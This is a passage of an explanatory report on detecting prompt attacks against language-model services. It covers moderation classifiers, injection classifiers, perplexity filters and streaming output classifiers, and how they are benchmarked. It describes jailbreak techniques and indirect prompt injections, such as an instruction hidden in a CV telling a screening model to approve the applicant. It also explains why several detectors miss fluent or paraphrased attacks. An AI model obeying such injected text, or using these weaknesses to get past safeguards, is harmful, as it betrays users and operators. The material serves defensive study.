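# Detecting prompt attacks on language model services: moderation classifiers and perturbation tests

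## Prompt attacks and where a detector can stand

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by repeatedly predicting the next token (a small piece of text) and adding it to the end. Companies offer these models through chatbots and programming interfaces, and they prohibit some uses. A prompt attack is an input written to make a model do something its developer or operator has prohibited.

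Many services run a detector alongside the protected model to catch these inputs. Moderation classifiers score the text of a prompt, or of a prompt together with the model's answer. Perturbation tests alter the prompt slightly, such as by deleting a few characters or swapping in a synonym, and check whether the protected model's response changes. They rely on the observation that many attacks stop working after small changes to the prompt, while an ordinary question usually gets much the same answer.

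### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications, and a recruiter types a request to score one candidate. The service fetches the candidate's CV and combines it with the recruiter's request in one long text, with the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) at the top. The model reads that text and writes a verdict. The service then shows the verdict to the recruiter, or perhaps emails the candidate an invitation without anyone checking. *JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls these stages processing the input, querying the model and executing the downstream task.

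The operator's instructions and outside text, such as a stranger's CV, reach the model through the same channel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security holes in language model applications to this. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, compares the problem with an older one in databases, where attackers typed commands into form fields. Database engineers solved that by making the engine treat anything in a field as data. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

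How much damage an attack can do depends on what the system does with the model's answer. An agent is a system that sends the model's output to tools, such as a browser or an email account, and adds the results to the prompt for another round. David C advises designers of systems that call tools to assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

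Developers train language models on text that inevitably includes harmful material (Yi, Liu and colleagues, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, 2024), so they add safety training before release. They show the model examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer that people prefer, until it refuses harmful requests. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, but does not guarantee that it will refuse every wording of a harmful request.

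A jailbreak is a prompt attack that gets a safety-trained model to give harmful content it would normally refuse. A harmless analogy is a film studio's chatbot trained never to reveal a film's ending. The chatbot refuses when a fan asks for the ending directly, but reveals it when the fan asks for a story in which a character describes it. According to NIST, jailbreaks work because safety training can conflict with the model's training to follow instructions, and because the model can understand requests that its safety training didn't cover.

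People write some jailbreaks by hand and generate others with search algorithms or other language models. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes implicit attacks, which disguise the request, and multi-turn attacks, which spread it over a conversation. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain, because an attacker who finds one doesn't have to start over for each question.

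Prompt injection means placing instructions in the text a model processes so that it performs the attacker's task. In David C's hiring example, a candidate who never touches the screening system hides an instruction in the CV to approve the application, and the model treats it as an order. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and notes that a third party carries it out, often at the expense of the user. A service may ban a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but if a detector flags the CV, banning the recruiter would punish the victim.

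Terminology varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues call injections "hijacking", and NIST also uses the term "direct prompt injection", which includes jailbreaks by the user. An injected instruction can contain a jailbreak, so the two types overlap.

A jailbreak seeks forbidden content, so a detector should be able to find that content in the request or at least in the answer. An injection may contain no such content. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a spam filter built on a language model reviews a lottery scam to which the attacker has appended text that redirects the model to judge something unrelated. The model answers that the message is not spam, and the scam reaches the user. A classifier that looks for violence, hate or sexual material has no reason to flag either the appended text or the model's answer. To catch this attack, a detector has to recognize that the text contains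 instructions where it should contain only data, or that the model has stopped doing its assigned task.

Blocking known phrases is a poor substitute, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C warns against relying on it and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the vulnerability. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that in mid-2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software, still described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI.

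### Before, during or after the answer

Wang and colleagues classify detectors by when they act, and *HE-Guardrail* (2026) uses the same division. A detector placed before generation reads the prompt and can block it before the protected model runs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most such detectors added almost no delay, and a few shortened the average response time because the model doesn't have to answer blocked prompts. But the detector has to guess from the prompt alone what the model will do with it, which is hard when a request is well disguised.

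During generation, a detector can use signals from inside the protected model, such as hidden states or gradients. Hidden states are the numbers the model computes on the way to each token, and gradients measure how sensitive a chosen output is to small changes in the input or the model's parameters. Using these signals requires access to the model's internals, which a company has if it runs its own model but not if it rents one through an interface. A service can also run an ordinary text classifier on the answer while the model is still writing it.

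A detector that runs after generation can read the finished answer, and a harmful answer is often easier to recognise than a disguised request. However, the user waits longer. When Wang and colleagues ran the same detection model in both positions, the version that read answers always took longer than the version that read prompts. The check also protects an agent only if it comes before the action, since a classifier that runs after the agent has sent an invitation can only record what happened.

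Where a detector sits is separate from how much of the conversation it reads. A multi-turn attack can consist of messages that each look innocent, so a detector that reads one message at a time may have nothing to flag. Some detectors read the whole session, but *HE-Guardrail* still describes multi-turn attacks as among the hardest for any of them to catch.

Perturbation tests don't fit neatly into this scheme. Zhang and colleagues place JailGuard, the test they built, before the querying stage, while Wang and colleagues classify it as a detector that acts after generation. The classifications differ because the test runs before the user receives an answer but needs the model's responses to reach a decision. When a prompt arrives, the detector makes several altered copies of it (eight in JailGuard's standard setting), sends them to the protected model and compares the responses. The service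 then releases an answer or blocks the request. This process adds model queries even when the prompt is harmless. Where an answer can trigger an action, the service must also prevent the responses to the copies from triggering it.

Some perturbation methods mitigate attacks as well as detect them. *SoK* (2025), a different survey from the one by Wang and colleagues with the same short title, distinguishes detection, which flags an input, output or internal state, from mitigation, which intervenes to make it safe. SmoothLLM, an early perturbation method, does some of both. It takes a vote over the responses to randomly altered copies of the prompt and bases the reply to the user on the result. NIST notes that this multiplies the queries per prompt and might lower output quality.

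### Counting catches, misses and false alarms

One of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested for comparison was simply another language model, GPT-3.5, which they used to identify attack prompts. They ran it on 4,000 attack prompts and 6,000 benign ones. The percentages they report translate into these counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 3,511 | 489 | 4,000 |
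| Benign prompts | 2,256 | 3,744 | 6,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attack prompts that the detector flags. In this test it flagged 3,511 of 4,000, or 88%. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 2,256 of 6,000, or 38%. One false alarm was a request for a list of red wines to go with steak, apparently flagged because the user asked for the list in "bullets". Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, here 3,511 of 5,767, or 61%. Unlike the other two rates, precision depends on how common attacks are. Two in five prompts in this test were attacks, and precision falls steeply when attacks are rare.

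Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags an input. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Perplexity filters, for example, score how improbable a text looks to a language model, on the theory that machine-made attack strings look like gibberish. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both set the threshold at the highest perplexity they found in a collection of plainly worded harmful prompts, but their results were very different. The filter in JailGuard's comparison caught 99% of attacks but also flagged 94% of benign prompts, which makes it useless. Wang and colleagues' filter had the fewest false alarms of the thirteen configurations in its test, but it missed 96% of attacks on average. The two tests used different attacks. They also used different scoring methods, and a threshold means little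 without its scoring method. Zhang and colleagues scored short stretches of each prompt rather than the prompt as a whole.

None of these figures gives the chance that an attack works. For that one needs the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the forbidden result from the whole defended system. As Wang and colleagues define it, an attempt succeeds only if the detector lets it pass and the model then produces the harmful content. For a detector that reads prompts, this gives

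attack success rate = (share of attacks the detector lets through) × (share of those that the model answers harmfully).

The second factor can outweigh the first. Wang and colleagues sent 315 harmful questions in Bengali to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. With no detector, 4.4% of them succeeded, and the model resisted the rest on its own. Prompt Guard, a lightweight classifier also from Meta, flagged none of the questions, so the success rate stayed at 4.4%. That figure alone could make Prompt Guard look like an excellent detector on these prompts. WildGuard, another open classifier, flagged about a fifth of the questions when applied to the prompts, but the success rate was again 4.4%, because nearly all the questions it flagged would have failed anyway.

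Zhang and colleagues avoid this by testing only on attacks that had already worked against the protected model, on the grounds that failed attacks matter little to developers. Of 300 prompts from one jailbreak method, only two passed this filter. On such a set, the detection rate is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the detector stops. The attack success rate on unfiltered attempts is the share of all attempts that get the attacker what they want. An operator deciding whether a detector is worth its cost needs the first, while someone estimating the remaining danger needs the second and cannot get it from a detection rate. In the table above, the share of attacks missed is close to the attack success rate because every attack had already worked once. The 489 misses imply a success rate of about 12%, give or take the randomness in the model's answers.

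Two details can make comparisons between papers misleading. The first is how strictly harmful answers are judged. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and counted only answers that scored five out of five as harmful; a laxer judge would count more of the same answers as successful attacks. The second is what counts as a miss. In their results, a detector that reads prompts misses whenever it lets an attack prompt through, but one that reads answers misses only when it lets a harmful answer through. The miss rate therefore equals the success rate for every classifier that reads answers, which makes those classifiers look better on misses than the ones that read prompts.

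### What the attacker knows

All the rates above also depend on the attacker. A static test uses attack prompts made without regard to the detector, often from a published collection, so it measures how well the detector catches attacks already in circulation. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and changes the attack in response. Detectors that do well in static tests can do far worse against adaptive attackers.

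Much published testing falls between the two. Wang and colleagues used some attack prompts that were fixed in advance and others that search algorithms had tuned to the protected model, and every detector faced these same prompts. The attacks they call adaptive generated new prompts for each defended system. This is a harder test than a fixed list, but an automated attack that reacts to refusals is still a weaker test than a person who has studied the detector and looks for attacks it misses.

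How far an attacker can adapt depends on their access to the system. NIST defines white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. With black-box access, the attacker can send queries and see the responses, but knows little or nothing else. Intermediate cases are called grey-box. A white-box attacker can compute which changes to a prompt make the forbidden answer more likely, while a black-box attacker must use trial and error. NIST regards white-box tests as a way to examine a system against the worst case, and black-box attacks as the most practical.

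An attacker may have different access to the protected model and the detector, because they are separate programs. For example, a company can keep its main model secret but guard it with a classifier that anyone can download. Keeping the model secret gives only partial protection, because attacks developed on one model can work on others. Yi and colleagues report that Zou and co-workers used white-box methods to compute attack strings that also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose internals they could not see.

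## Classifiers that read the prompt

A moderation classifier scores how likely a text is to break a written policy. Companies first used these classifiers on people's comments and posts, and later put them in front of language models. Developers write the policy, label examples under it, train a model on the labels and choose a threshold. Their decisions at each step limit which prompt attacks the classifier can catch.

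### From a written policy to a score

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service. The content policy has five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some of these have levels of severity. Sexual content, for example, ranges from medical and educational material, which the policy allows, to material involving minors. Context also matters, so quoting someone's hateful remark to comment on it is not a violation.

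People then label example texts under this policy. OpenAI's labellers had to rely on their own judgement when instructions were vague, which made the model's data inconsistent. The company held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and rewrote the instructions with more examples.

Harmful text is rare in real traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. Labelling random samples would have wasted most of the labellers' time, so OpenAI used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose which texts to label. The classifier scored a large pool of traffic, and the developers picked a mix of random texts, texts with high scores and texts with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way broke the policy in some respect, compared with 3.4% of texts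 chosen at random.

Harmful texts are rare, which also distorts quality checks, because a labeller who marks everything as harmless will agree with an auditor almost all the time. For each category, OpenAI therefore audited ten texts that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the model had scored above 50%. To find wrong labels, it split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. Auditors then checked some of the texts where the model disagreed with the label.

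Training on public datasets alone worked poorly. On OpenAI's traffic, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored only 0.063 for self-harm, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and summarises precision and detection rate over all thresholds. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled ones from the traffic raised this to 0.621. The public examples were mostly short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while prompts to a language model are usually much longer. A classifier's results on one kind of text are therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another, and this limitation applies to every benchmark score below.

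The classifier is a small GPT model. OpenAI replaced its final layer with eight small networks, which separately score each main category and each of the three most severe subcategories. By June 2024 the service covered eleven categories and returned a true-or-false verdict and a score for each, according to *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tested it on reader comments in German newspapers. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) describes the later omni-moderation model, which also takes images.

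Markov and colleagues also looked for shortcuts the model had learned. An early version labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, because such words appeared often in hateful training examples. OpenAI generated pairs of sentences from the same template, one about a group of people and one about an object such as a black blanket, to train the model to base its label on the whole statement. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

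In another check, Markov and colleagues deleted as much of each flagged text as they could while keeping its score high. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe expressions, so the model was relying mostly on relevant text. But a classification based on 16 characters is fragile, and they acknowledge that the model was weak on typos and deliberately altered text. Only about 5% of its training data was in languages other than English.

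### A language model as the classifier

Meta took a different approach with Llama Guard, training a full language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to answer a question about a conversation. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue that existing moderation tools fit chatbots badly because they enforce a fixed policy and don't distinguish between what a user asks and what a model answers.

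Llama Guard's input has four parts: the policy in plain words, an instruction to judge either the user's or the assistant's messages, the conversation, and the required answer format. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the user's message "safe" and the assistant's "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning.

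A written verdict is not yet a score, but a language model computes one on the way to it. Before it picks the next token, the model assigns a number z to every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities:

P(token t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Inan and colleagues chose the labels so that "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token. The score is then simply

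score = P(first token is "unsafe" | policy, instruction, conversation).

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 and "safe" nearly all the rest. Its most probable answer is "safe", but an operator who has set the threshold at 0.2 would still flag the text. To score a single category, the operator puts only that category into the policy and reads the probability of "unsafe".

Training took surprisingly little data. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and three quarters of these went into training. Only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide or self-harm. Presumably the approach works because the underlying model already contains a lot of information about such subjects and only has to learn how to output it.

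Inan and colleagues also wanted the model to follow whatever policy it was given, so they edited the policies in the training examples. Sometimes they deleted the category that a text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". An operator can therefore drop or replace categories without retraining, or add two to four examples for each category to show what violates it. But the guard reads its policy and the suspect text in one input, so in principle it shares the weakness that David C describes in language models.

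### Moderation models in 2025 and 2026

Later models keep this basic design. Llama Guard 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* page, it covers eight languages and follows a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives the most detail about how such classifiers are made now. The team trained Qwen3Guard, a family of open classifiers, on more than 1.19 million examples, about 85 times as many as Llama Guard had. Language models wrote many of the examples and did much of the labelling. Several Qwen models voted on each text, and the team checked the method against a small set of human labels. To stop the classifier from reacting to sentence patterns, the team paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form,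 such as asking how to make a bomb and asking how to make a cake.

One of Qwen3Guard's nine categories, "jailbreak", applies only to prompts and covers only explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training. A classifier with such a category can flag an attack for its form even if the subject looks harmless.

The Qwen Team also added a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". To find examples, it split the training data in two and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. When the two disagreed about a text in the other half, the team labelled it controversial. An operator can run the classifier in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. *SalamahBench* (2026), an evaluation of safety in Arabic, used the 8-billion-parameter version and extracted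 the labels from its written output. A separate streaming version scores an answer token by token as the protected model writes it.

The Qwen Team compared its classifiers with others on seven English prompt sets, using the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the detection rate. F1 is high only when both are high. The table gives results for two of the sets and the average over all seven. The two Qwen3Guard averages were calculated for this report from the individual scores.

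| Classifier | ToxicChat | Aegis | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 53.8 | 71.5 | 79.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.3 | 67.8 | 75.9 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 70.8 | 89.4 | 85.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | 71.5 | 90.3 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 68.9 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 82.8 | 76.0 | 86.3 |

The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 for its 8B Qwen3Guard model, the best in the comparison, but it calculated this figure using the better of the model's two modes on each set. An operator can't do that, because they don't know in advance which mode will suit the next prompt. With either mode fixed, Qwen3Guard scores slightly below PolyGuard.

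The gap between the modes is more informative than the ranking. Switching from strict to loose raises the score on ToxicChat by 14 points and lowers it on Aegis by 15. The classifier is the same, but the people who labelled the two sets used different standards for what counts as harmful. Markov and colleagues saw the same effect in 2022, when OpenAI's classifier beat Google's Perspective API on data labelled under OpenAI's policy and mostly lost to it on data labelled under Perspective's. So Llama Guard 4 may have scored below its predecessor on all seven sets partly because it follows a different policy. A competitor also ran the test. All these scores measure agreement with labels for harmful content, not how often a classifier detects prompt attacks.

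One response to disagreements about policy is to let each operator supply its own. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model, reads the operator's policy at run time. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model that also labels content according to a supplied policy. Llama Guard could already do this to some extent, and Inan and colleagues report success with policies that the model had not seen in training. This approach lets a service respond quickly to attacks, because the operator can add a newly discovered type of abuse to the policy without collecting thousands of examples. However, the operator has to be able to describe the abuse, and even a clear description of harmful content doesn't help detect an attack that contains none.

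### Classifiers for injected instructions

A moderation classifier tends to miss injections like the one in the lottery scam, because they contain nothing that its policy forbids.

Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that combines Microsoft's Azure content detector, a software library named AuditNLG and a small language model trained for safety checks. It correctly classified 60.41% of their 10,000 prompts, of which 4,000 were attacks and 6,000 were benign. A detector that never flagged anything would have classified 60% correctly.

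The detector caught 49.48% of the attacks. Its precision was 50.52%, which means it also flagged about 32% of the benign prompts. Half of the attacks were injections, which Zhang and colleagues say the Azure component can't identify.

In *UniGuardian*, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) tested several classifiers on five prompt sets, most of which contained injections. They built three of the sets from ordinary tasks, adding to half of the tasks a sentence that told the model to abandon its task and print a letter of apology. They measured each detector by its auROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign prompt. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. OpenAI's moderation service and the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 both stayed between 0.49 and 0.59 on every set. A general-purpose language model, which was not limited to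 a list of harms and was asked whether it would allow the prompt through to a chatbot, did better, with results between 0.58 and 0.87.

Developers have therefore trained separate classifiers on examples of injected text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (2025) is one of the best known, with versions of 22 million and 86 million parameters. The larger version is about a hundredth the size of Llama Guard 3. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) groups Prompt Guard 2 with similar models from the companies Deepset and ProtectAI. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields, a hosted service, checks both the user's prompt and attached documents for attacks.

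Classifiers with specialised training can still perform poorly. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Prompt-Guard-86M had an auROC of 0.50 on three of five sets and no more than 0.57 on the others. For a detector that returns only yes or no, an auROC of 0.5 means that it flags attacks and benign prompts at the same rate, so it could be flagging nearly everything or nearly nothing. Lin and colleagues were also presenting their own detector, which did better on most of the sets, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

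These classifiers are known to raise false alarms, because someone who asks a chatbot to explain prompt injection will use many of the same words as a real attack. ProtectAI released NotInject, a set of 339 benign prompts with such vocabulary, together with its classifier PIGuard. Munirathinam uses NotInject to argue that published accuracy figures can overstate how well classifiers work. PromptSentinel-X, a classifier from 2026, reached 98.49% accuracy with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, but its 465 test records came from the same collection as its training data. A classifier in a deployed service will receive text from many other sources.

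A more basic difficulty is that the same sentence can be a legitimate instruction in one place and an injection in another. "Translate this into French" is an ordinary request when the user types it, and possibly an attack when it appears in a CV. A classifier that receives the combined prompt cannot reliably distinguish the two. Checking each outside document separately helps, because the classifier can then treat any instruction in it as suspect, but some documents, such as recipes and software manuals, consist mostly of legitimate instructions.

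### The claim of a structural ceiling

Munirathinam goes further and writes that "input-side detection has a structural ceiling on subtle indirect injection." He added this claim in a July revision of his paper, which first appeared in April 2026. If it were true of every detector that reads the prompt, developers would have little reason to keep improving these classifiers.

Munirathinam tested prompt-shield, an open-source detector he develops, on 8,276 attack prompts from three published collections, none of which he had used in designing it. It caught 63% of them overall. On average, it caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, about 99% of attempts to steal data, and about 37% of attacks in which the embedded instruction looked like a legitimate request. Munirathinam describes this last result as a plateau between 35% and 45% and calls it a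 property of the attack class.

However, Munirathinam had switched off every part of prompt-shield except its regular expressions, which are handwritten patterns of characters that software searches for in a text, such as a known phrase with some allowance for variation. He left out the product's machine-learning classifier because its output can vary from one computer to another and he wanted exactly reproducible results. That is a reasonable choice for a baseline, but the test therefore measured how well a list of known patterns handles attacks that avoid those patterns. It does not show how a trained classifier would have done on the same prompts.

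The plateau is also uneven. Detection rates within the subtle category ranged from 11.7% to 75.4%, and in one of the three collections, the rates for a whole group of attacks were between 12% and 32%. In other tests in the same paper, detection depended heavily on wording. The regular expressions caught 978 of 1,000 attacks in a collection full of direct commands, but only one of 60 in a collection of mostly paraphrased ones.

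Two other techniques in prompt-shield also read only the input. One adapts a method that biologists use to compare protein sequences. It lines up the words of a prompt with 187 known attack phrases, treating synonyms as near matches and allowing extra words in between. On the 60 mostly paraphrased attacks, this raised the number caught from one to 14, with no false alarms among 56 benign prompts. On NotInject, however, false alarms rose from three to 13 out of 339. The new false alarms were on requests like asking to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration.

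The other technique comes from forensic linguistics. An injection adds a second author to a document, so the detector looks for sudden changes in features like sentence length and capitalization. Munirathinam first tested it on documents he had generated with the detector in mind, where adding it to the regular expressions raised the number of attacks caught from 24 to all 30. He then generated 50 new documents containing 30 injections that imitated the tone of the surrounding text, and the style detector on its own caught none of them.

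On those same 50 documents, the style detector, the alignment method and the regular expressions together caught 22 of the 30 paraphrased indirect injections, or 73%, still without the machine-learning classifier. That is well above the supposed ceiling. The test is small and the documents came from templates, so 73% is not a reliable estimate of performance elsewhere. The combination caught every attempt to steal data or misuse a tool, but only about a sixth of the attempts to extract the system prompt. Still, the ceiling is supposed to hold for all detectors, so a single one that exceeds it on this kind of attack is enough to cast doubt on it.

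The paper comes closest to testing the classifier's contribution in a run on 20 short attacks. Prompt-shield caught 14 of them without the classifier and all 20 with it. Those attacks used explicit commands, so the results don't show whether the classifier helps detect subtle attacks.

A better argument for some kind of limit doesn't depend on regular expressions: the same text can be harmless or an attack depending on its context. Suppose an email contains the sentence "Please send the quarterly figures to this address." If the user has asked an assistant to deal with requests in the inbox, sending the figures is part of the job. If the user asked only for a summary, an assistant that sends them has followed an injected instruction. No detector that sees only the email can get both cases right, but one that also receives the user's request and the source of each passage could tell them apart.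 Munirathinam's measurements support a narrower and less surprising conclusion, that lists of patterns miss attacks written in ordinary language.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter needs no policy and no labelled examples of harm. It runs the prompt through a language model, often a small and old one, and measures how badly the model predicts it. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, the perplexity is

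PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

Each term in the sum is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token, based on the tokens before it. The perplexity is 20 if every token had a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if every token had a probability of 1 in 5,000.

The filter is good at detecting attacks built by search algorithms that try out tokens and keep the ones that push the protected model towards the forbidden answer. The resulting strings look random, and a language model assigns a low probability to almost every token in them.

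The string may be only a small part of the prompt. If a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, followed by 20 random-looking tokens at 1 in 5,000 each, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 50, because most of its tokens are ordinary. The last 20 tokens alone have a perplexity of 5,000. Many filters therefore score parts of a prompt separately.

NVIDIA includes such a filter in NeMo Guardrails, its software for building safety checks around language models. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* page, the filter computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of any prompt longer than 20 words and flags the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. It catches 49 of 50 attacks with computed strings and has a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. The detection rate is weak evidence of the filter's accuracy because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest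 perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so nearly all of them were bound to exceed it. The false-alarm rate is more meaningful, since it shows that ordinary English prompts rarely exceed the threshold. NVIDIA warns of many more false alarms on computer code and on other languages.

The filter catches random strings because a language model predicts them poorly, so it misses attacks written in fluent text. A jailbreak in the form of a story consists of normal sentences, and a language model predicts them about as well as any other story. The same is true of an instruction hidden in a CV. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a perplexity detector had an auROC between 0.19 and 0.33 on the five sets of prompts. A value below 0.5 is worse than guessing and means that the attacks tended to be easier to predict than the benign prompts. Adding a plain English sentence to a short or awkward text probably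 makes the whole easier to predict.

NVIDIA offers a second rule that divides the length of a prompt by its perplexity and flags high values, which belong to prompts that are long and easy to predict. Many handwritten jailbreaks fit this description, but so do many harmless prompts, particularly long sets of instructions like those in a system prompt. With NVIDIA's default threshold, the rule catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of other prompts.

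The perplexity filter in Zhang and colleagues' comparison caught 99.43% of the attacks, including fluent ones, but let only 5.77% of the benign prompts pass.

The threshold of 1.51 explains this. It was the highest score in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and each prompt was scored by its most surprising stretch of ten tokens. If 1.51 is a perplexity, the model gives each token a probability of about two in three on average, or about one in five if the figure is the natural logarithm of a perplexity. Few texts are that predictable throughout, and one unusual stretch is enough to flag the whole prompt. Longer prompts contain more stretches, so they are more likely to exceed the threshold.

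The benign prompts included role-play, logic puzzles and general-knowledge questions, which vary much more in style than AdvBench does. A threshold based on AdvBench therefore separates prompts that resemble AdvBench from nearly everything else, whether or not they are attacks. The filter's precision was 41.29%, compared with the 40% that flagging every prompt would have given, since attacks made up 40% of the test set.

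## Classifiers that follow the exchange as the model answers

Some prompts can't be judged until the model has answered them. Suppose a fan asks the film studio's chatbot for a bedtime story about a detective. If the story gives away the ending of the studio's new film, the studio will want to block it, but a classifier that reads only the prompt would have to predict whether the story will do so. A classifier that reads only the answer can't distinguish a spoiler from a harmless remark when the answer is "the gardener", because the difference depends on the question.

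Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built classifiers that keep scoring a conversation while the model writes. They take more compute than a check on the prompt, so it matters whether a better prompt classifier could do the same job.

### A limit in theory

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that prompt filters significantly faster than the model they protect cannot always work. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a source of attack prompts that make the model produce harmful output and that no such filter can tell apart from the harmless prompts.

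The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The filter has much less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because a company with a trusted filter as powerful as its model could use the filter's technology in place of the model.
- The filter's developers can send the model test prompts during training, but the filter has no full access to the model's internals when it is in use.
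- The filter must let most harmless prompts through. Otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel. Cryptographers have plausible candidates but no proof.

Moderation classifiers generally meet the first assumption. Even a classifier as large as the protected model does far less computation if it outputs a one-word verdict while the model writes a long answer.

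Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the answer, including filters with more computing time than the model. This result applies only where harm is hard to recognise, and they accept that filtering answers is otherwise trivial. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of clients. Instructions for making a weapon are usually easier to recognise, although the classifier may need some knowledge of chemistry or biology.

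Both results show that a troublesome model exists, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may be contrived. But they note that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how often such attacks would work on models that companies deploy. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model, but it doesn't determine how many attacks a particular classifier catches on a particular model. It also doesn't apply to detectors that can read the model's internals.

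### Training data from a list of rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which is narrower than a general moderation service. Anthropic designed it to stop universal jailbreaks that would help people without expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, so a classifier that occasionally lets an answer through could still make the work much harder.

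The "constitution" in the name is a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. The permitted list also includes harmful subjects from other fields, such as phishing scams, because this classifier was meant to detect only content about chemical weapons.

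Anthropic turned the lists into training data in three steps. First, a language model without safety training wrote questions on every subject in the lists, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed accidental refusals. Next, Anthropic made more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Finally, it added ordinary questions and answers that contractors had collected.

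For the prototype that outside testers attacked, Anthropic also had a language model invent new jailbreaks. Anthropic dropped these examples from the later chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless ones were so close to the restricted subjects that they made the labels unreliable.

Adding examples from the permitted list to the training data improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, compared with training on the restricted examples and the general pool alone. This is probably because Anthropic chose thresholds that kept false alarms below a fixed limit, so a classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions lower scores can use a lower threshold and catch more attacks.

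Anthropic can respond to a new kind of misuse by adding a rule, just as an operator can who supplies a written policy at run time, but Anthropic then has to generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

### One classifier for the prompt and one for the answer

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier works much like Llama Guard and also takes its score from the probability of the next token.

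The output classifier receives only the answer, so it might not be able to decode an answer written in code. Anthropic therefore trained the input classifier to block any prompt meant to set up a code between the user and the model, whatever the subject.

The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so users don't have to wait for a finished answer. The service stops the answer as soon as the score exceeds the threshold. The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on the part written so far.

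Suppose an answer has T tokens, t₁ to t_T, and a label y that is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The training loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, is

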